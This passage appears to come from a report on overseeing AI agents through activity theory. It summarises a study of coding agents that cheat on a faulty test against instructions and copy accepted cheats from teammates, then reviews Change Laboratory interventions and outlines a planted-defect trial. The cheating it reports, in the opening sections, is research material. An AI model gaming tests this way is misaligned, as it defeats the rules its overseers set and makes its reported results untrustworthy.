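In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gives a strong reason not to test one agent alone and then use many together, though this would seem reasonable if agents are tools. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules.

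When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the jump from 7% to 94% comes from a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team agents saw an empty record without the sentence, only 4 of 68 did. An experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer measure of the teammates' influence. The first accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the main model, and from 9% to 86% for an older model, gpt-4.1.

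In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours and nothing carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. Rejecting cheats didn't solve the problem either. When an AI reviewer judged the work, it turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. (Vaid gives no figure for comparable agents that saw no cheat, so some of the 59 might have cheated regardless.)

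A supporter of the tool model can accept all this, because the record is an input and any tool may behave differently when its input changes. But the supporter would have to give up the idea that an agent has a fixed failure rate that a team can measure once. The team needs to test the agent together with everything it can read, including other agents' work.

### A community with norms, or imitation

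Vaid interprets the results using research on social norms, which has found that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. The case for calling the agents participants would be much stronger if they formed a community in activity theory's sense, with a shared object and its own unspoken rules.

The labels provide the best evidence for norms. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% of the time when the record included one more line showing that an audit had reversed the acceptance, even though the code they could copy was the same. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out what caused a model's behaviour.

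Other results look more like imitation. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected in the record. In one experiment, a working cheat with no author raised cheating among single agents from 4 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no difference. When the experimenters presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. A chat message in which the cheater endorsed the method had no effect, which is surprising if what mattered was peer approval. Vaid acknowledges the alternative explanation, that agents simply learned from the record a method that worked.

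The habit didn't last as one would expect a norm to, either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Honest agents could influence the others. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Once the cheat was recorded as accepted, 82% still cheated after the warning. But the experimenters had planted the honest agents and fixed the prompts for their messages, so this isn't a community enforcing its own rules. The warning also gave useful information by naming the faulty test.

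The most plausible reading is that these agents imitate, and do so more readily when the text they are given suggests that imitation is allowed. That doesn't require a shared object or a community. The permission came from an automatic check, and people had decided what the check would accept. In terms of activity theory, Vaid's data can be read as showing a conflict between two rules that people made, a written ban on tailoring code to the tests and a procedure that accepted code because it passed them. Human reviewers face a similar conflict when their team requires careful review but accepts anything that passes its tests. In Vaid's data, though, the conflict changed behaviour without anyone being tired, ambitious or afraid of a deadline, so the change can be explained without assuming that the agents have motives.

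The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. According to Vaid, other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

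### What an overseer would inspect

An overseer who regards the agent as a tool would check what it has permission to change, compare its summary with its log, and test it on cases with known answers. In Vaid's teams, she would also inspect the shared record as part of the equipment, and might remove rejected cheats from it. Nobody has yet tested whether removing them works.

If she regarded the agent as a participant, she would start with the handover and ask who gave the agent its goal, whether anyone told it when to stop, what other agents had passed to it, and whether whoever checks the result is independent of whoever produced it. She would notice that the agent now decides how to divide up her reviews. She would also look for conflicts between what the instructions forbid and what the acceptance procedure rewards. The risk is that she might expect the agent to have traits only people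 have, such as a colleague's embarrassment at being caught.

These inspections overlap, and a sensible overseer would do most of both. It is less obvious that the theory can justify combining them, because its parts are supposed to have distinct functions. The best way to combine them probably uses a distinction that Warmington accused Engeström of blurring, between dividing tasks among specialists and dividing authority between managers and staff. An agent can be part of the division of tasks, since people assign it work that colleagues used to do, but not the division of authority. It may have permission to delete a database, but nobody can hold it to account for doing so, and it has no interests of its own to bargain for.

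On this mixed view, people remain the only subjects of the activity, and agents carry out actions within it on their behalf. This view is coherent, but saying that agents perform actions means either dropping Leontiev's requirement of a conscious goal or leaving open whether agents meet it. Tewari and Persiani's distinction between having needs and adopting them allows the same arrangement.

An analyst could also use the mixed view to explain anything, by calling the agent a tool when its display fails and a participant when its instructions fail. A team can guard against this by recording, before the agent starts work, who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, who checks the result and who may accept it. If the agent both chooses the steps and checks the result, the team can predict that the reviewer will miss faults the agent's checks don't cover, and test that prediction by planting a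 few such faults.

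## Whether expansive-learning interventions restore control

A team that plants a few faults in its agents' work may find that its reviewers miss most of them. Activity theorists would help the team redesign the work, including the purpose of the reviewing, rather than start by retraining the reviewers. They call this expansive learning. If people lose control because of how their work is arranged, rearranging it should restore some of that control. If a redesign did so, it would also be better evidence for the theory than a diagram drawn after an accident. Researchers in the Helsinki tradition have run workplace interventions since the 1980s, so there is a record to judge them by, although very little of it concerns AI.

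### The seven actions of expansive learning

Expansive learning is for situations where nobody knows the right way to do the job, so people have to learn a new way of working while they invent it. Most training assumes that a teacher already knows the right way. *Expansive Learning in a Library* (Engeström, Rantavuori and Kerosuo, 2012) divides the process into seven actions. The software examples here are invented.

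People begin by *questioning* accepted practice, as when a reviewer says in a meeting that her approvals no longer mean much. They then *analyse* the situation by tracing its history or working out how its parts affect one another. The team might trace its approval rule to the time before agents. Next they *model* a possible solution in a simple form that everyone can see, such as a one-page chart of which changes a person must read. They *examine* the model by arguing about it and trying it out, which may reveal that nobody can sort the changes by risk beforehand. They then *implement* it in their daily work, *reflect* on how the process went, and finally *consolidate* the result into a stable practice.

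According to the theory, Engeström's four kinds of contradiction appear in turn: a vague tension during questioning, a clash between parts of the system during analysis, remnants of the old practice during implementation, and friction with neighbouring activities during consolidation. The learning counts as expansive only if the object of the work widens to include more people and a longer period. A quicker approve button wouldn't meet that condition, but a team probably would if it and the support staff who hear about defects began to follow how the product behaves over a year.

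### Double stimulation

In one of Vygotsky's experiments, a person waits in a room for an experiment to begin, but nobody comes. She wants to leave but feels obliged to stay, and for a while she can't decide. Then she notices the clock and decides to go when the hand reaches the top. When it does, she leaves almost automatically. *Formative interventions for expansive learning and transformative agency* (Sannino, Engeström and Lemos, 2016) uses this example to explain double stimulation. The first stimulus is a problem that gives a person conflicting motives, and the second is something she turns into a sign and uses to control her response to the problem.

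A reviewer torn between approving unread code and delaying a release could use a written rule much as the waiting person used the clock. For example, her rule might be to delay the release if she can't explain a change to the login code. That could strengthen her self-control, in Sterz and colleagues' sense, but it wouldn't help her understand the code, and it would give her no causal power if her manager could overrule her.

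A Change Laboratory applies double stimulation to a group. Researchers present evidence of a recurring problem as the first stimulus and offer a conceptual tool, usually Engeström's triangle, as the second. They expect participants to replace the triangle with one of their own tools.

### How a Change Laboratory runs

Researchers held the first Change Laboratory in Finland in 1995. A typical one has six to twelve weekly sessions of about two hours and at least one follow-up session. Sannino and colleagues describe one held in autumn 1998 at a middle school in Jakomäki, a disadvantaged part of Helsinki.

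The researchers first spent about two months gathering evidence. They saw students sitting on the corridor floors during breaks who said, when asked why, that there was nothing else to do. The school's 27 teachers watched a video clip of this in a session and immediately took it as a sign of apathy. Yet they also described the students as energetic, and energetic students are harder to control. The teachers were unsure whether to trust the students or control them.

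For the historical analysis, the teachers split into groups by the decade they had joined the school, and each group described the school's work and contradictions at that time. Each teacher then took home a blank triangle and filled it in for the school they would like to have. The teachers chose six changes to try. The most ambitious was a "Final Project", in which final-year students worked for a semester on a topic of their choice and could use the result to raise a grade. The original plan left out most of the recent immigrants. Their teachers objected in the last session, and the group changed the plan.

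In 1999, 71% of the final-year students completed a project, and in 2000 the share rose to 91%. The researchers also classified 161 passages in which the teachers talked about students. In the first three of seven phases, 6 of 30 passages were mainly positive. In the sixth phase, 41 of 47 were, and in the last, 25 of 40. (The published chart labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to exactly 161, the number of passages.)

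These results are encouraging, but the study had no similar school without a Change Laboratory for comparison, and members of the team that ran the intervention also classified the talk. The teachers may have spoken well of the students mainly because the students were finishing good projects. If so, the project changed the teachers' minds, and a head teacher might have had the same success by introducing it without a Change Laboratory.

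### Helsinki's children with several illnesses

Another Helsinki project, which Engeström describes in his 2001 article, dealt with a problem closer to lost control. Several organisations treated the same child, and none oversaw all of the child's care. The city relied heavily on expensive hospital care, and its Children's Hospital had a reputation for holding on to patients. As costs rose, politicians wanted local health centres to do more. Children with asthma and severe allergies often drifted between the hospital and the health centres. In 1997, a three-year-old whom Engeström calls Simon made 29 visits to four places, including 14 to his own doctor at the health centre and 11 to a hospital ear clinic.

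The hospital invited about 60 doctors, nurses, managers and other staff to ten three-hour sessions, which ended in February 1998. Hospital staff sat on one side of the room and health-centre staff on another. The researchers showed videos of patients' cases, and some parents attended, which made it hard to blame the families. In the first case, the hospital had begun treating a boy for asthma symptoms in August, but his own doctor had still heard nothing about it by mid-November. Hospital staff suggested that the health centre had lost the papers, and health-centre staff replied that the hospital often failed to send them. The hospital's head physician conceded only towards the end of the session that somebody should check whether the record had been sent.

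He already had a solution in mind, the "critical pathway", which sets out a sequence of procedures for a particular disease. The health centres had their own tool, a long-term relationship between a patient and a doctor. Engeström found a contradiction between these tools and a new object, the child who has several illnesses and moves between institutions. A pathway covers one disease, and the relationship with the doctor was in practice suspended when the child entered hospital. Both institutions also had to keep costs down, which conflicted with caring for children who needed so many visits. In the seventh session, the head physician asked the colleague designing the allergy pathway how to keep such children from ending up on several pathways at once. The colleague admitted that they would be on several.

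By then the participants had been working on an alternative for some time. In the fourth session, a small group led by a head nurse proposed a month's trial in which the hospital's outpatient clinic would send written feedback after every visit. The others rejected this because of the paperwork. The group came back a week or so later with a proposal for negotiating who was responsible for what, and in the sixth session this became the "care agreement". It had four parts:

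- The child's own doctor at the health centre coordinates care across all the institutions.
- If a child visits the hospital more than once, the hospital doctor and nurse draft a plan that says who will do what, and send it to the family and the other doctors.
- Anyone involved who finds it necessary can ask for a negotiation, in person, by telephone or by email.
- After an unplanned visit or a change of diagnosis or plan, the others receive a copy of the medical record without delay.

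The copied record gives the child's own doctor better epistemic access, and the right to ask for a negotiation gives her some causal power. Both terms are used for overseeing agents, and Engeström doesn't use them. Her causal power may not be much, because the hospital she coordinates doesn't have to obey her. The participants also left the pressure to save money in place and hoped to relieve it by avoiding unnecessary visits. Avis and Warmington would have expected that limit, because they doubt that such projects change the wider distribution of power.

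Practitioners began to use the care agreement in May 1998. Engeström's article shows in detail how they arrived at it, but not whether it worked. He writes that the cycle was still incomplete and that putting the agreement into practice had caused new tensions. He gives no figures on whether children like Simon made fewer visits, whether their doctors received records sooner or whether the children's health improved. *From mediated actions to heterogenous coalitions* (Engeström and Sannino, 2020) retells the case without adding such figures. The case is good evidence that people from rival organisations can agree on a new way of sharing responsibility, but not that they regained control of the children's care.

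### How much the researchers steer

The two accounts of the Helsinki project differ on a small point that matters for deciding whose solution it was. In the later account, a hospital doctor uses the phrase "tying of knots" to describe the quick, flexible collaboration that these children needed. According to the 2001 article, he was echoing a researcher who had suggested the term "knotworking" earlier in the same session. The doctor therefore didn't think of the idea unaided, though he may well have found it useful.

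The library study tested more systematically whether participants merely follow the researchers' plan. In autumn 2010, staff of a University of Helsinki library met for eight sessions to redesign their services for research groups, and members of four such groups joined some of the sessions. Engeström and colleagues went through all 4,184 speaking turns and identified 281 expansive actions and 68 other actions, such as passing on information. The table groups the expansive actions by session.

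| Action | Sessions 1–4 | Sessions 5–6 | Sessions 7–8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 19 | 3 | 14 | 36 |
| Analysing | 53 | 50 | 10 | 113 |
| Modelling | 32 | 6 | 26 | 64 |
| Examining the model | 0 | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Implementing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Reflecting | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Consolidating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sessions roughly followed the sequence the theory predicts until the seventh, when the staff went back to questioning and modelling, largely because of one librarian. The researchers counted seven departures from what they had intended for a session, and this librarian was behind five of them. He kept objecting that the plan concentrated on tailor-made services and neglected standard courses. In the seventh session he proposed a pyramid with standard services at the bottom and specialised ones at the top. His colleagues took up the idea, and it changed the project's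 outcome.

This is fairly convincing evidence that participants can redirect a Change Laboratory, and a reason not to exclude the colleague who complains about every new procedure. But the researchers also intervened. One of them made the pyramid the task for the next session. When a librarian presented a version in which contact with clients decreased towards the top, a researcher asked whether it should increase instead, and the librarian agreed. The team that led the sessions also decided afterwards what counted as a departure from its own plan.

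Researchers can also shape the result before the first session through the way they describe the work. *Five methodological dilemmas when implementing an activity theory transformative intervention* (2024) reports an example involving anatomy teachers at an Australian university. The researcher had a long-standing interest in video and included it throughout the first diagram of the teachers' activity. The teachers rebuilt the diagram, but the researcher still found a fault in the description of the object after leaving the field. A researcher who arrived at a software firm convinced that permission prompts were the problem could easily build that assumption into the first diagram too.

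The library figures provide little evidence about lasting change. None of the actions was classed as consolidating, perhaps because the analysis left out the follow-up sessions. The 16 implementing actions were all demonstrations or preparations, although outside the sessions the librarians completed a guide to managing research data, which one of the groups used. *The dialectics of authoring expansive learning* reports later interviews with people at the library, which found that knotworking was still generating new solutions. A model for the entire university library had replaced the one the staff designed, but they didn't experience this as a loss. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out whether an idea has survived, but they are poor evidence of whether it has improved the service.

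### Teachers who stopped creating agents

One recent intervention does involve AI agents. In *An Activity-Theoretical Approach to Teacher Professional Development in Pedagogical AI Agent Design*, Xin, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated why teachers who had learned to create agents for teaching soon gave it up. In the first cycle of the study, 218 teachers took part in a comprehensive training programme, and within three weeks 87% of them had stopped creating agents.

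The researchers tracked the teachers' behaviour and interviewed them. They concluded that giving up was a rational response to contradictions in the system around the teachers, which had frustrated their psychological needs, and not a sign that they lacked ability. In the second cycle, with 26 teachers, the researchers redesigned that system to address the contradictions. They drew on activity theory and on self-determination theory, which holds that people stay motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. They report that the teachers' capacity and willingness improved.

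The first cycle counts against the idea that training is enough, since most people who completed the training stopped anyway. The second is harder to interpret. Ability and willingness rose together, so either could have made the difference, which weakens the claim that ability wasn't the problem. Trainers can also give 26 people far more individual attention than 218. To separate the effect of the redesign from that of a smaller group, the researchers would have needed another 26 teachers who received the original programme with the same amount of attention.

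The main difficulty in judging control is that teachers can engage with agents without overseeing them. A teacher could create a new agent every day and never check whether it gives pupils wrong answers. Another might stop because she noticed wrong answers and couldn't correct them. She would count among the 87%, although she had seen a problem and acted in time, as effective control requires. Greater willingness might make oversight worse if teachers became reluctant to withdraw an agent they had worked hard on. A direct test would give each teacher an agent with a known error and record whether she found it and corrected or withdrew the agent before any pupil used it.

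### Comparison groups and safety outcomes

Activity theorists seldom use comparison groups, partly on principle. Sannino and colleagues object to randomised trials with predetermined end results, because researchers who specify the desired outcome in advance leave participants little room to invent something better. This is a good argument against fixing the solution in advance, but a much weaker one against fixing a measure. However a software team redesigns its reviews, its customers will still care how many serious defects get through.

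One early project, the study of the Finnish cleaners who vacuumed backwards towards the door, did have a comparison group. It included a three-day course in which cleaners learned to analyse and design their own work. Engeström and Sannino report that three months later, the cleaners who had taken the course worked significantly more in line with its approach than the comparison group did. The intervention did change behaviour, but it was a course designed by the researchers, and the measure was how far people did what the course had taught. We can't tell from that whether the offices were cleaner or the cleaners under less strain.

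Accident prevention seems a more promising place to look for safety outcomes. In Brazil, researchers have combined the Change Laboratory with MAPA, an existing method of accident analysis. Jackson Filho, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions from the Change Laboratory to the Analysis and Prevention of Accidents*, explain that MAPA was meant to replace the practice of blaming accidents on the victim. The combination makes sense, because people who understand why an accident happened still have to change the work. Changing the work is difficult in some workplaces. Lopes, Vilela and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges to Change Laboratory Learning in a Dynamic and Complex Civil Construction*, deal with a building project, where the work keeps changing as the building goes up. A software team whose agents change every few months is in a similar position.

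To show that a Change Laboratory makes work safer, and doesn't just explain accidents better, researchers would have to compare accidents, or at least dangerous errors, in workplaces with and without one. According to a summary in Sociology Lens of a systematic review of accident prevention, measures directed at individuals give only limited protection. This gives some indirect support to activity theorists' preference for changing the organisation. But a firm can change its organisation without a Change Laboratory, for example by putting a guard on a dangerous machine or abolishing a bonus for speed.

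Other safety researchers have shown that a controlled test is feasible in a workplace. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn ran a field experiment with a control group. The two groups were alike beforehand, but afterwards safety climate and behaviour were better among employees who had received the intervention. Within that group, both were higher for employees who had experienced more positive changes to their work procedures and a more positive attitude from their supervisor. Accidents weren't an outcome, and the intervention wasn't a Change Laboratory, but activity theorists could borrow the design.

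### A Change Laboratory for the review team

The following plan is this report's own and applies to the invented review team whose agents doubled its changes to 80 a week. For ten weeks before the sessions, researchers plant two silent defects a week in the agents' work. Someone outside the team knows where the defects are and, before they reach a customer, removes any that the reviewers miss. The team agrees to this beforehand, and managers don't see results for individual reviewers.

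The planted defects provide both a baseline and the first stimulus. In the opening sessions, the team examines a defect that several people approved, the display that hid it and how long they had to review it. The product manager who sets the release dates and someone from customer support also attend. Without the manager, the group could end up like Warmington's children's services staff, who understood their problem but didn't confront the people who could solve it. The team then works out when it adopted the approval rule, when it began using the agents and what its juniors used to learn from writing code.

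The team has to choose for itself what to design next. It might produce a page, similar to the Helsinki care agreement, for people to fill in before an agent starts a risky task. They would record who set the goal, what evidence would show that the result works and who can hold up the release. The team tries the new arrangement for a month and revises it. The researchers then plant another 20 defects over ten weeks, and some more half a year later, to see whether any improvement has lasted.

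The intervention takes time that the team doesn't have. If six people attend ten weekly two-hour sessions, they spend 120 hours in total. The team has only 200 hours for reviewing over those ten weeks, so taking the sessions out of that time would use up 60% of it. Unless the firm paid for extra hours, the intervention would cause the problem it was meant to solve.

The main measure is how many planted defects the team notices and stops in time. If a reviewer spots a defect but the release goes ahead, it counts as a miss, because she has no effective control over the release. The researchers also count how many good changes the team delays, and they record whether a person or a program caught each defect. A team might sensibly install a better automatic checker. Fewer defects would then get through, but the reviewers might be no better at catching them, and Gan and Gan's model suggests they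 could get worse. The researchers could test this by switching the checker off for a few of the planted defects.

Suppose the team catches 8 of the 20 planted defects before the Change Laboratory and 11 of 20 afterwards. Chance could easily produce an improvement of three, and the reviewers might also be more careful because they now know about the planted defects. The plan therefore needs several teams, assigned at random to three groups. One group holds a Change Laboratory, another spends the same number of hours practising how to find defects, and the third carries on as before. All three groups know that researchers are planting defects, and people who took no part in the sessions count the defects caught.

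If the usual catch rate is 40% and the Change Laboratory raises it to 55%, about 170 planted defects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two groups, provided each defect were an independent test. But defects that the same team reviews aren't independent, because some teams are better than others. With 20 defects per team and a modest correlation of 0.05 between results from the same team, the number needed is

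170 × (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 330,

or about 17 teams in each group. Only a large firm or several firms together could manage that. None of the interventions described above is a trial of this kind, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one.

If the Change Laboratory teams improved clearly more than the teams that had practised finding defects, that would be the best evidence so far that redesigning the work restores control. If practice did just as well, a firm would have little reason to choose the more complicated method, unless the teams that had practised lost their gains within half a year and the Change Laboratory teams didn't.
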